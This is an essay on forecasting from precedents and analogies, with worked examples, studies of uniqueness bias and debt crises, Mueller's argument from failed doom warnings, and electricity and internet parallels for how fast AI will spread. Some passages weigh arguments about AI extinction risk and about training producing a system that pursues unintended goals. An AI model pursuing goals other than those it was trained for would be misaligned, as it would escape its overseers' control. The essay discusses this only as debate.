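The list of what is presumed is the valuable one. In 1979 American officials learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and presumed it was a new and aggressive move. The uproar damaged an arms treaty then before the Senate. The brigade had been there for years, and the New York Review of Books points out in its review of *Thinking in Time* that none of the main participants had asked when it arrived.

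May also advised groups to keep discussing any analogy until they had noted at least three likenesses and three differences. Donato expects this simple exercise to weed out false analogies. It will catch the weakest ones, but the analogy between SARS and COVID-19 would have passed, since anyone could have named three of each in January 2020 without mentioning transmission before symptoms.

For the X-ray forecast, the combined lists might look like this:

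| Feature | Earlier program | New program | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinic decides whether to buy | Yes | Yes | Known, shared |
| Reads other scans besides X-rays | No | Yes | Known, different |
| Doctors distrust a machine's reading | Yes | Yes | Presumed |
| Clinics store their images digitally, as the program requires | Few did | ? | Unclear |

The last row matters most, but the method doesn't guarantee that the forecaster will think of it. A feature that nobody writes down won't be in any of the lists, as the mortgage modelers found with the loan officer's impression of a borrower. Philosophers have looked for a formal rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, but Bartha (2020) agrees with the skeptic John Norton that no universal rule exists. The forecaster can still make the list longer by questioning people who know the field.

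### Step 3: Ask six questions

Questions 1 to 3 come from the three failed forecasts. Questions 4 to 6 come from the arguments over AI takeoff, adoption and regulation.

1. *Is there a threshold between the two cases?* One lay between SARS and COVID-19. Thresholds are likely wherever the outcome is all or nothing, such as a bill that either passes or fails. The forecaster then has to find out which side the new case is on.

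2. *Do they sit at different points on a curve?* The labor market of 2022 did. The first bag of fertilizer on a poor field adds far more to the harvest than the tenth, so records of first bags make a poor forecast for the tenth. The quickest check is whether the new case lies inside the range that the past cases cover.

3. *Has behavior changed since the record was made?* Subprime lenders stopped looking closely at borrowers once they could sell the loans. A forecaster can look for a new way of getting paid, a new rule, or people who have learned what the forecast measures and now aim at that.

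4. *Does the system now produce an input that used to come from outside?* Suppose a fishing club puts 500 trout into a lake every spring. The number of trout stays roughly level for twenty years, because it depends on the club's budget. Then the trout begin to breed. The twenty years of records are accurate and nearly useless, because growth now depends on how many trout there already are. The parallel question for AI is what happens when AI does the research that improves AI, which human researchers used to supply.

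5. *What did the precedent have to build that already exists now?* A technology that had to wait for wires, roads or trained staff spread at the speed of the wires, roads or training. If its successor finds them in place, the old delay has no cause. The question also works in reverse, because the precedent may have had something for free that the new case lacks. The gardener's plum tree had a neighbor's tree to pollinate it.

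6. *Who controls the technology, and who pays if it stops?* A town council has closed a noisy bar before, so residents expect it to close another. But the second bar belongs to the town's largest employer, and a fifth of the council's revenue comes from the company. The noise is the same and the law is the same, and the council will probably behave differently. This question matters most for forecasts about what governments will do.

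Question 5 leads to a difference in the X-ray forecast. The earlier program could read only digital images, and most clinics at the time kept theirs on film. Many have since gone digital for reasons unrelated to AI. This also casts doubt on the mechanism in the forecaster's third sentence, since clinics may have held back because they lacked digital images rather than trust. She should write a second version.

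A checklist made from known failures will catch differences that resemble them but can easily miss a new kind. It will also flag differences that don't matter, because almost any pair of cases will yield a yes to at least one question. A yes only means that a factor might matter, and separate tests are needed to decide whether it should change the forecast.

### Step 4: Measure the suspect, cheapest first

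Before measuring anything, the forecaster can work out how much the answer could change the forecast. Suppose the old program's sales records show that 80 percent of clinics with digital images were using it after five years, against 20 percent of clinics with film. If storage caused the gap, the forecast for the new program must lie between 20 and 80 percent, depending on how many clinics now store images digitally. That range is wide enough to justify finding out. If the two rates had been 28 and 24 percent, she could have skipped the question.

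When there are several suspected differences, it makes sense to start with those that are easiest to measure. Checking existing data, such as the interest rates on subprime loans, takes almost no effort. Small samples, such as the contacts of the first few hundred patients in an outbreak, come next, followed by trials and large new surveys.

How easy a factor is to check should only determine when the forecaster checks it. If it also determines which factors make the list, the forecaster will make the same mistake as the mortgage modelers, who thoroughly measured everything on the loan form but nothing the form left out.

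In the X-ray case, a small sample is enough. The forecaster calls 50 randomly chosen clinics and finds that 35 of them, or 70 percent, store their images digitally. With only 50 calls, the true share could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

### Recomputing the forecast

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for carrying a result from one population to another that differs in a known way. In a simplified form it reads

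P\*(y) = Σ P(y|z) P\*(z)

where the sum runs over all the values of z, and the symbols have these meanings:

- y is the outcome, here that a clinic uses the program after five years.
- z is the factor that differs, here whether the clinic stores its images digitally or on film.
- P(y|z) is how often the outcome occurred in the old cases with that value of z: 0.8 for digital and 0.2 for film.
- P\*(z) is the share of the new cases with that value of z: 0.7 for digital and 0.3 for film. The star marks the new population.
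- P\*(y) is the forecast.

Ten percent of the old clinics had digital images, so the old rate was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, the 26 percent the forecaster began with. For the new program, she keeps the two rates and changes the weights, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The forecast rises from 26 to 62 percent, though she has assumed nothing new about doctors or the quality of the program. Each extra percentage point in the share of digital clinics adds 0.6 points to the forecast, so the 13-point uncertainty in her telephone sample becomes about 8 points in the forecast.

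Pearl and Bareinboim give a formula for applying an experiment's results to a different population. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, measure a treatment's effect in each age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The researchers weight the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment, called standardization, for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution is to work out when it is legitimate, since it can be invalid for several reasons.

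**The factor may be a stand-in for something else.** Perhaps only wealthy clinics had digital images fifteen years ago, and they bought the program because they had money to spare. Since then digital storage has become cheap and most clinics have it, but only 10 percent are wealthy, as before. In that case nothing relevant has changed, and the right forecast is still 26 percent. Pearl and Bareinboim's version replaces age with language skill, which goes along with age but does not itself affect how people respond to treatment. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they merely learn the language younger. When nobody has recorded age, the data can look exactly the same in both situations, and more figures on language skill would not help. More figures on image storage would not help the forecaster either, who has to learn why the old clinics bought the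 program, perhaps by asking some of them.

**The rates within each group may have changed.** The formula assumes that the rates of 80 and 20 percent still hold. If the new program is much better and the rates are now 90 and 40 percent, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 percent. If a scandal has made doctors warier, the forecast could be far below 62 percent. In the mortgage case these rates changed, so no reweighting by credit score could have corrected the forecast.

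**The technology may change the factor.** Some clinics will replace film to use the new program. The 70 percent from the telephone survey will then be out of date before the five years are up, so the forecaster needs the share of clinics that will have digital images once the program is on sale. If that share is 90 percent, the forecast would be 74.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing causal relationships as arrows and marking each variable whose workings might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that it works the same way in both. If every variable is marked, nothing carries over from the precedent. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers tend to list threats to validity publicly but keep their assumptions private, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. A forecaster should invite that criticism by writing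 "clinics with digital images will take to this program as readily as they took to the last one" next to "62 percent," so that a doctor who knows better can correct her.

The formula cannot be used when the new population includes a group that was missing from the old one. If no clinic had digital images fifteen years ago, there is no rate to put in for the 70 percent that have them today, and sampling more old clinics would not supply one. Forecasts of AI adoption will have this problem if AI systems start to install themselves and train staff.

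## How to decide whether a difference matters

Asking the six questions about a pair of cases will produce a list of differences. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates the basic form of an argument from analogy with cigarettes: cigarettes do harm and governments regulate them, AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways, so governments should regulate AI. The argument depends on what counts as relevant, and it is easy to decide that by whether one likes the conclusion. A forecaster needs a rule for judging relevance that she would accept whichever way a difference moved her forecast.

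### Five tests

A difference should change a forecast if it passes five tests.

1. *It has a mechanism.* "The old X-ray program came out fifteen years ago" is a difference, but nothing follows from it. "The old program could not read film, and most clinics used film" explains why clinics didn't buy it.

2. *It has a direction.* The mechanism should make the outcome more likely or less likely. Calling AI unprecedented does neither. That is a reason to widen the range around a forecast, but it doesn't say which way to move the middle.

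3. *It has a rough size.* The forecaster compares this with how much the past cases varied among themselves. If earlier technologies took anywhere from 10 to 40 years to spread, a difference worth six months can be ignored.

4. *Somebody measured it before the outcome.* Afterward, almost anything on the list can serve as the explanation. Figura and Waller passed this test in 2022, when they published their equation, their numbers and the rise in layoffs that would prove them wrong while unemployment was still low.

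5. *The forecaster looked just as hard for differences that point the other way.*

The fifth test is easy to skip because people tend to stop looking once they have found one good reason to change a forecast. In the invented X-ray case, the forecast rose from 26 to 62 percent because many more clinics now store their images digitally. Suppose the forecaster then asks what advantages the earlier program had. She learns that the government offered a grant toward the price to half of the digital clinics and half of the film clinics, and that the grant has since ended. With the grant, 90 percent of digital clinics and 30 percent of film clinics bought the program. Without it, 70 and 10 percent did. These rates average to the 80 and 20 percent she used before. The new forecast is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, so her first correction was accurate but left the forecast ten points too high.

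### Uniqueness bias

The best evidence that people find differences too readily comes from project managers. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) draws on cost and schedule records from 34 organizations and interviews with the leaders of 219 finished IT projects, though some projects lacked figures for some outcomes. The leaders rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

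| Outcome | Projects | Relationship with the uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | 5 percentage points higher for each point on the scale |
| Chance of a cost overrun of 76% or more | 167 | 1% at a score of 1, 37% at a score of 10 |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | Not significant |
| Benefits compared with forecast | 38 | Not significant |

Leaders gave 59 of the projects a score of 7 or higher, and for every one, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a similar earlier project in the same organization or industry. One project that scored 10 was the installation of a standard warehouse software package in the Czech Republic, by a company that ran the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites. *The Uniqueness Trap*, an article for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, reports that the project's manager explained the score by saying nobody had used the software in the Czech Republic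 before. A new country could matter because of its language or labor law, but the manager named no such mechanism.

The main weakness is that the leaders gave their scores after the projects had ended, when those who had gone far over budget had a motive to say that no comparison was possible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out statistically, but they think it unlikely to be the full explanation, because the scores also rose with features such as shifting requirements and unknowns in the design. The leaders could equally have been noticing real difficulties, although those features did not help to explain extreme overruns once the model included the score. *The Uniqueness Trap* calls the bias the cause of the overruns, but a correlation of this kind can't establish that. The finding that nearly all the claims of uniqueness were false is firmer, though the standard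 was loose, because one earlier project of similar scope was enough to disprove a claim, whether or not its costs would have predicted the new project's costs.

This evidence is most relevant to narrow questions about AI, such as whether a hospital's new AI system will come in on budget, because thousands of organizations have installed complicated software. Data on 219 IT projects can't show whether anything resembles AI as a whole, which is a harder question.

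Even a poor precedent can be useful, as Flyvbjerg learned from a Swedish civil servant who had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants. No country had yet done this as a planned program, and Flyvbjerg first said he couldn't help because he had no data. But the official had noticed that consultants put the risk of cost overruns lower for this work than Flyvbjerg had found for roads and bridges, which people have been building for centuries. That made no sense, so the official proposed using the figures for roads and bridges as a floor. He knew that inexperience raised the risk, but not by how much. That was enough to set a lower limit, which the government adopted.

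The same research group has also found a difference that holds up. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) started from the assumption that IT projects carry the same cost risk as 22 other types of project, but the data showed that they carry more.

### "This time is different"

Investors make a similar mistake about debt. *This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) assembled records of defaults, banking crises and inflation for 66 countries that produce about 90 percent of the world's output. Most earlier comparisons began in 1980, and thirty years of data can make an event look rare even if it is common over two centuries. Between 1800 and 2006 there were five waves in which governments stopped paying their foreign debts, and in two of them nearly half the world's countries were in default at once. The lulls between waves lasted a decade or two, long enough for people to decide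 that the problem had gone away. The paper came out in April 2008, during another lull, and Greece defaulted in 2012.

They also tested a claim, made by investment banks and the International Monetary Fund, that poorer countries had become less likely to default on foreign lenders because their governments now borrowed mostly at home. The claim specified a mechanism and the direction of its effect. But domestic debt had already averaged more than half of all public debt for most of the period since 1900, and governments had defaulted anyway, so heavy domestic borrowing did not distinguish the new cases from the old ones. A forecaster should first check whether the old cases really lacked the feature, since this takes little work.

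Some things really were different, though. Denmark, Belgium and Thailand have never defaulted on their foreign debts. The median default lasted six years before 1946 and three years afterward, perhaps because countries and their creditors learned to settle faster or because bailouts made creditors more lenient. An economist who predicted in 1946 that defaults would become shorter would have been right.

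In *This Time Is Different*, Rogoff and Reinhart (2009) say that experts have claimed each time that the current case is an exception. The data posted with the book cover debts, defaults, banking crises, inflation and exchange rates, but not the claims themselves. To find out how often the claim is false, someone would have to list every boom in which people made it, including the booms that ended without a crisis.

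### Remembered failures

Failures make better stories than successes, so writers describe them more often, and precedents look less reliable than they are. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions from precedent, of which 80 come true and 20 fail. If writers describe 15 of the failures and 2 of the successes, someone who reads about all 17 will conclude that precedents fail about 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

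People rarely write case studies of precedents that held, such as a railway line that cost about as much as railway lines usually do, so a forecaster who has just read about SARS, the soft landing and the mortgage models will probably trust precedents too little. Forecasters can avoid this bias by choosing the cases before looking at the results, for example by taking every forecast of a certain type that was available in a given year.

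Lists of failed warnings, which are common in arguments about AI, have the same fault. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) covers nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming before it turns to AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 article announcing an age of famine and a 2019 prediction about the next pandemic. The prediction may have been wrong in its details, but a pandemic did begin in December 2019.

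### Mueller's argument from failed warnings

The political scientist Mueller (2026) makes this case at more length in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, responding to the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He doesn't attribute the claim, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had given an estimate of more than 10 percent earlier that month.

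Mueller quotes six earlier warnings. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. Soon after the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life was close, the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought wars would keep getting worse. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, and a 1982 bestseller, *The Fate of the Earth*, said humanity would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and extinction. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. In Mueller's telling, people went on to become alarmed about Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI.

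Most of these people were eminent and well informed, and several were certain. If alarm moves to a new subject whenever the old one fades, the amount of alarm probably doesn't depend much on the amount of danger. So Mueller gives a good reason to discount the mere fact that prominent people are frightened of AI. But past false alarms don't show that AI is safe. Judging that requires examining the arguments about how AI systems behave and what they could do.

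The record is also only weak evidence against a 10 percent estimate, though it is strong evidence against Morgenthau, who was sure. If each of the six catastrophes had had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. It would take 29 independent failed predictions to bring that chance below 5 percent, and several of Mueller's six are about the same war.

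The list is also not a fair sample. It leaves out John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the peace terms for Germany would lead to a worse war, and the epidemiologists who warned for years of a pandemic. Even Mueller's first example is only partly a failure, since the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people.

A common reply to arguments like Mueller's is that survivors always find that humanity has never gone extinct, whether they have been safe or lucky. This applies to little of his list, because people would have survived a nuclear war in 1985 to write about it, and only Wells and *The Fate of the Earth* discussed the end of everything. The reply is disputed even for extinction. If a guide tells a hiker that one in ten crossings of a field ends on a land mine, and she crosses it fifty times unharmed, she is right to doubt the guide, even though she could never have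 observed her own death. A reporter who interviews only people who made it across has less reason for doubt, because he would hear the same story however many mines there were. Philosophers disagree about whether humanity is more like the hiker or the reporter. Even if the reply is correct, it only removes a reason for calm and is not evidence of danger.

A better reply is that some warnings prevented what they predicted. In the 1970s chemists warned that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer has begun to recover. Mueller himself quotes a New York Times editorial that said, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." Societies usually decide to after somebody has raised the alarm, so alarm may have been the deciding factor in the precedent. If it was, a government that ignored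 new warnings because earlier dangers were avoided would be removing the reason they were avoided.

The reply that a warning prevented the outcome it predicted can excuse any failed prediction, so each case needs evidence that people acted on the warning and that their action was enough. The ozone case has that evidence. The fear of Japan does not, because there was nothing to prevent. Morgenthau can't use this excuse because he said nothing would help.

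Mueller also complains that a 10 percent forecast can't be proved wrong, since in ten years the forecasters can say they were "90 percent right." He is correct that the outcome will be weak evidence. Someone who today considers a 10 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk equally likely to be the right estimate would, after surviving the decade, still give the 10 percent estimate a 47 percent chance of being right. The remedy is to ask forecasters for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year and which failures will appear first.

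People who doubt the risk have also made wrong predictions. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) recounts a 2022 debate about AI models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4, released the next year, did it easily. But this evidence is selective, as Mueller's list is. Alexander picked one opponent's misses, and a critic could answer with the decades of failed predictions of runaway progress that Fisher and Severini describe.

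### Analogies on the other side

People who worry about AI risk also argue from comparisons, likening advanced AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, or a chimpanzee that grows up and attacks the person who lovingly raised it. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* recommends a critique by Matthew Barnett, who thinks most of these comparisons do more harm than good. He asks why the animal is a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy but which almost never attacks them. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly-seeming creature *could* be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that AI is more like the chimpanzee than the dog. Barnett suspects that people choose the chimpanzee because it supports the conclusion they already hold.

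Barnett also questions the comparison with human evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people now use contraception, so by analogy, training an AI toward one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Barnett asks why AI training isn't compared instead with what a person learns in a lifetime, which often does instill the intended values. Others have pointed out that each generation grows up and learns in its own surroundings, so modern people are not ancient people moved to a new environment. Their situation is closer to training a new system on different data than to releasing a trained one into the world.

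Barnett says an analogy can be evidence if it is one member of a reference class and the forecaster has searched for all the relevant cases, not only the frightening ones. This is the fifth test, which Mueller's list and the chimpanzee analogy both fail. Where no such class exists, Barnett wants arguments about AI systems themselves.

But reasoning directly about AI also relies on precedent, and Barnett's own forecast is an example. He expects AI to fit into human society because companies build and select it for human roles and train it on human writing. He calls this a simple extension of present trends, but the dispute is about whether those trends will continue. A modest compromise is to offer analogies in pairs, such as the chimpanzee and the dog, and say what evidence would favor one over the other.

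People often argue against every precedent at once by claiming that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around whatever slowed earlier technologies. This is the hardest claim to test. It has a mechanism and a direction, but people usually leave the size of the effect open, and nobody can measure it while present systems don't count as intelligent enough and future ones don't exist. Critics say that no evidence could refute such a claim, which is the complaint Mueller makes about the 10 percent. Its defenders can fairly reply that some reasoning from first principles is unavoidable, but they could make the claim testable by breaking it up. Someone who expects AI to remove a particular obstacle can say which one, how much of the delay it caused in the past, and what share of the work involved is already done by AI systems.

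## Electricity, the internet and the speed of AI adoption

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually point to electricity. Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, but it took until about 1919 for electric motors to drive half of the machinery in American factories, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay of about four decades to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Whether AI will face a similar delay depends on what caused the one in factories.

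### How electricity got into factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) draws on what engineers and managers wrote at the time to describe how factories were powered. In a typical steam-powered factory of 1880, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and if the engine broke, the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when this meant that the work traveled back and forth across the room.

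Factory owners brought electricity into this arrangement in three steps:

1. From 1883 they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned 1,200 looms.
2. In the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then stop one department while another worked overtime, and they could put departments in separate wings.
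3. By the 1920s the usual practice was to put a motor on each machine, which did away with the shafts.

The early steps mainly saved coal. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the product's cost, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total. Removing the shafts was worth much more. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the belts had been, let daylight in through the roof and extend a building without rehanging shafts. An engineering professor who collected factories' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from early enthusiasts, so the typical factory probably gained less.

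Even so, most owners took another twenty years to follow. Few would scrap equipment that still worked, so the new layout mostly came with new buildings. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its shafts in 1962. Power was also expensive at first. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and utilities overtook them only once large steam turbines had made central power cheap. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. Manufacturers also had to work out how best to use electricity. Until the 1890s most thought of it as a way to bring power to the building, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group motors for many jobs.

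The table combines Devine's figures with the horsepower counts in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Share of motor capacity on purchased power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | no figure | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
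| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour of work rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 percent over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half in the second decade. Other things also changed in the 1920s, but when David compared industries, he found a strong link between the surge in productivity and the spread of motors on individual machines.

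The often-cited four-decade delay in electricity adoption includes about twenty years in which the technology was unfinished. David dates the main components of a general electricity supply to 1902 or 1903. Electric motors took only about sixteen years from then to supply half of the power that drove factory machinery. Anyone who applies the delay to AI has to decide whether AI today resembles electricity in 1882 or in 1903, and the choice moves the forecast by two decades.

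### What David did and did not claim

In 1987, after American businesses had been buying computers for years, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that it was too early to be disappointed. He returned to the argument with newer figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Computers supplied about 0.6 percent of the services that US businesses got from all their equipment in 1979 and about 14 percent by 1990, which put computers roughly where factory motors had stood in the early 1900s.

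Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that a new method cuts the cost of a product by a share s, and that a share D of output uses it so far. Average cost is then 1 − sD, if the old cost was 1. When D follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at the halfway point, and productivity growth peaks slightly later, at

D = (1 − √(1 − s)) / s

David's general result is that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of output uses it. For a method that cuts costs by a quarter, the peak comes at 54 percent. A forecaster who looks for the payoff when sales of the new equipment are growing fastest in percentage terms will be looking too early.

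David drew only limited conclusions from the analogy between the dynamo and the computer. The ratio of small factory motors to all factory power grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and the share of computers in business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. David calls such matches probable coincidences, not evidence that the same mechanism is at work. He held that the dynamo's history could not show whether computers would ever raise productivity or how fast they would spread, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make. People who use electricity to predict when AI will have its effects are drawing a stronger conclusion from the precedent than David did.

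In 1998 the economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison of computing with electricity, arguing that the price of computing was falling much faster than the price of electricity ever had. David disputed this, citing estimates that prices fell 7.9 percent a year for computer services and 7.0 percent for electric power. His better reply was that price had not determined how fast owners adopted electricity. They were slow because they had to change buildings, machines and routines, and cheaper power did little to make those changes easier. The same reply applies to people who expect fast reorganization because AI keeps getting cheaper.

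### The internet and the fax machine

Forecasters can also choose a precedent that makes a technology look less important than it is. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the magazine *Red Herring*, Krugman (1998) predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically and that by 2005 or so its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

Krugman based his view on an objection to Metcalfe's law, which enthusiasts were citing. Under the law, the number of possible connections in a network grows roughly with the square of the number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. He argued that most of those pairs are useless because "most people have nothing to say to each other." The objection is fair, and it describes the fax machine well. Once an office could fax its customers and suppliers, it gained little from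 being able to fax everybody else.

When Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, he missed that people could build new uses on the internet after joining it. A fax machine can't do much besides send pages. Anyone on the internet could open a shop or start a search engine, and everyone already connected could use it the same day. A new user could therefore be a valuable customer even to people who had nothing to say to her. By 1998, Amazon had already been selling books online for three years. David, writing in January 2000, noticed that the internet's common standards let almost any personal computer join, and he expected an entirely new class of applications within and between organizations.

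Krugman's forecast had mixed results. The internet kept growing, and Econlib (2010) noted that productivity growth had not fallen as the column predicted. Econlib (2014) quotes Krugman admitting he was wrong to doubt that a productivity boom was coming. But in a reply published 25 years after the column, he defended the part of the forecast about economic impact. Official figures show a modest rise in productivity growth from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and no great boom over the whole period. This is a reasonable defense against people who thought information technology would transform growth, but it doesn't support comparing the internet to the fax machine, because national productivity figures can't isolate the internet's contribution, let alone the fax machine's.

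Krugman was wrong about how many people would use the internet and how much they would use it, but he may have been roughly right about national productivity. He could have made the productivity forecast without the usage forecast, because he also argued in the column that faster computers are an input and that nobody should assume output will rise to match.

### AI as normal technology

The fullest case for slow diffusion today is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its transformative effects will take decades to arrive. They present this as the median outcome, without probabilities.

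They separate four stages that proceed at different speeds.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Some skills can't come from text and require slow or risky trials in the real world |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A model that does well on tests may not be reliable enough to sell |
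| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use the product | A developer builds simple apps with it | People have to learn it, and in risky work they need proof that it is safe |
| Diffusion | Use spreads and institutions adapt | Law firms change how they do research | Organizations, laws and habits change slowly |

A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages with an example from legal research. Building a new language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. According to the review, the work it discusses counts most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation.

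Many critics accept that tests don't always measure usefulness and that organizations slow the spread of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants both points but still predicts that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology has.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society, and that many of the limits along it lie outside the AI systems. An AI that improved its own design would not remove those limits, in their view. Their thesis doesn't depend on how good the next model is, so they were puzzled by readers who came round to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They also point to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", while most of his predictions about its social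 effects did not get even the direction right.

In the same reply they call their claim very weak and say many readers find it almost tautological. This is a problem for the forecast, because someone can accept that AI has to pass through products, adoption and reorganization and still expect each stage to take months. The estimate of "decades" comes from how long these stages took for earlier technologies, not from their existence, so it is a forecast from precedent and needs the same checks as any other.

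Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays up to August 2026 includes some that apply the framework to law, science and programming, but none that revise it. The most relevant, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), describes knowledge work as a sandwich: people decide what to build, somebody executes it, and people check the result and answer for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not shrink the outer layers, because companies will still need people who understand the system and take responsibility for it.

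Two parts of this argument are hard to test. The first is that when people can delegate a decision to AI, that decision stops giving a firm an advantage, and the valuable human decisions move to a higher level. This may be right, but it is hard to say what evidence could count against it. The second is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms and law. That is true, but whether they will do so is a separate forecast.

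### Which causes of the delay remain

The electricity argument is that firms will take decades to benefit from AI because they will have to reorganize, as factory owners did to benefit from electricity. Factories could buy electric power from 1882, but the big productivity gains came about forty years later because several obstacles slowed the reorganization.

The obstacles are the part to check, and only some of them are still there.

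| What held factories back | Is it there for AI? |
|---|---|
| Cheap power had not reached them | Hardly. Users already have computers, phones and an internet connection, though suppliers have to build data centers |
| Owners would not scrap working plant | Partly. A user has little hardware to replace, but firms keep old software and procedures |
| Toolmakers had designed machines for belts | Partly. Most software expects a human user, but AI can write code to connect one system to another |
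| People had not worked out what it was for | Yes |

Two of the six questions from the search procedure apply here. One is what the precedent had to build that already exists now. For AI, that is most of the supply network. The other is whether the system now produces an input that used to come from outside. Electric motors could not redesign a factory. Detroit Edison, a utility that wanted to sell more power, had to lend motors to manufacturers and send engineers to install them. AI can do some of the equivalent work itself, such as moving records between systems or writing instructions for staff.

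Both answers suggest that AI will spread faster, so a forecaster should look just as hard for something that would slow it down. Unreliability is a good candidate. Nobody had to inspect each turn of a motor-driven lathe, but people have to check much of what an AI system produces, and that takes the time of the staff who know the work best.

Diffusion can be split into access (people can use the technology), regular use (they use it often) and reorganization (they change how they work to suit it). These differences don't all affect the same part.

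### Access

Electricity is already a poor precedent for how quickly people gain access to AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the personal computer 20 percent after three, the earliest point they could measure. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a follow-up by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), put the figure for generative AI at about 55 percent in August 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys, gives 62 percent for May 2026.

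Generative AI's lead over the internet is smaller if its adoption is counted from well before ChatGPT. In the comparison mentioned in the first section, which uses the earlier start, generative AI reached about the same share of adults in its fifth and sixth years as internet access had reached among households in year five. Counting from ChatGPT's release seems fairer for comparing access, since the public could not use a good chatbot earlier. The earlier start is fairer for comparing how long the technologies took to become usable, as 1882 is for electricity.

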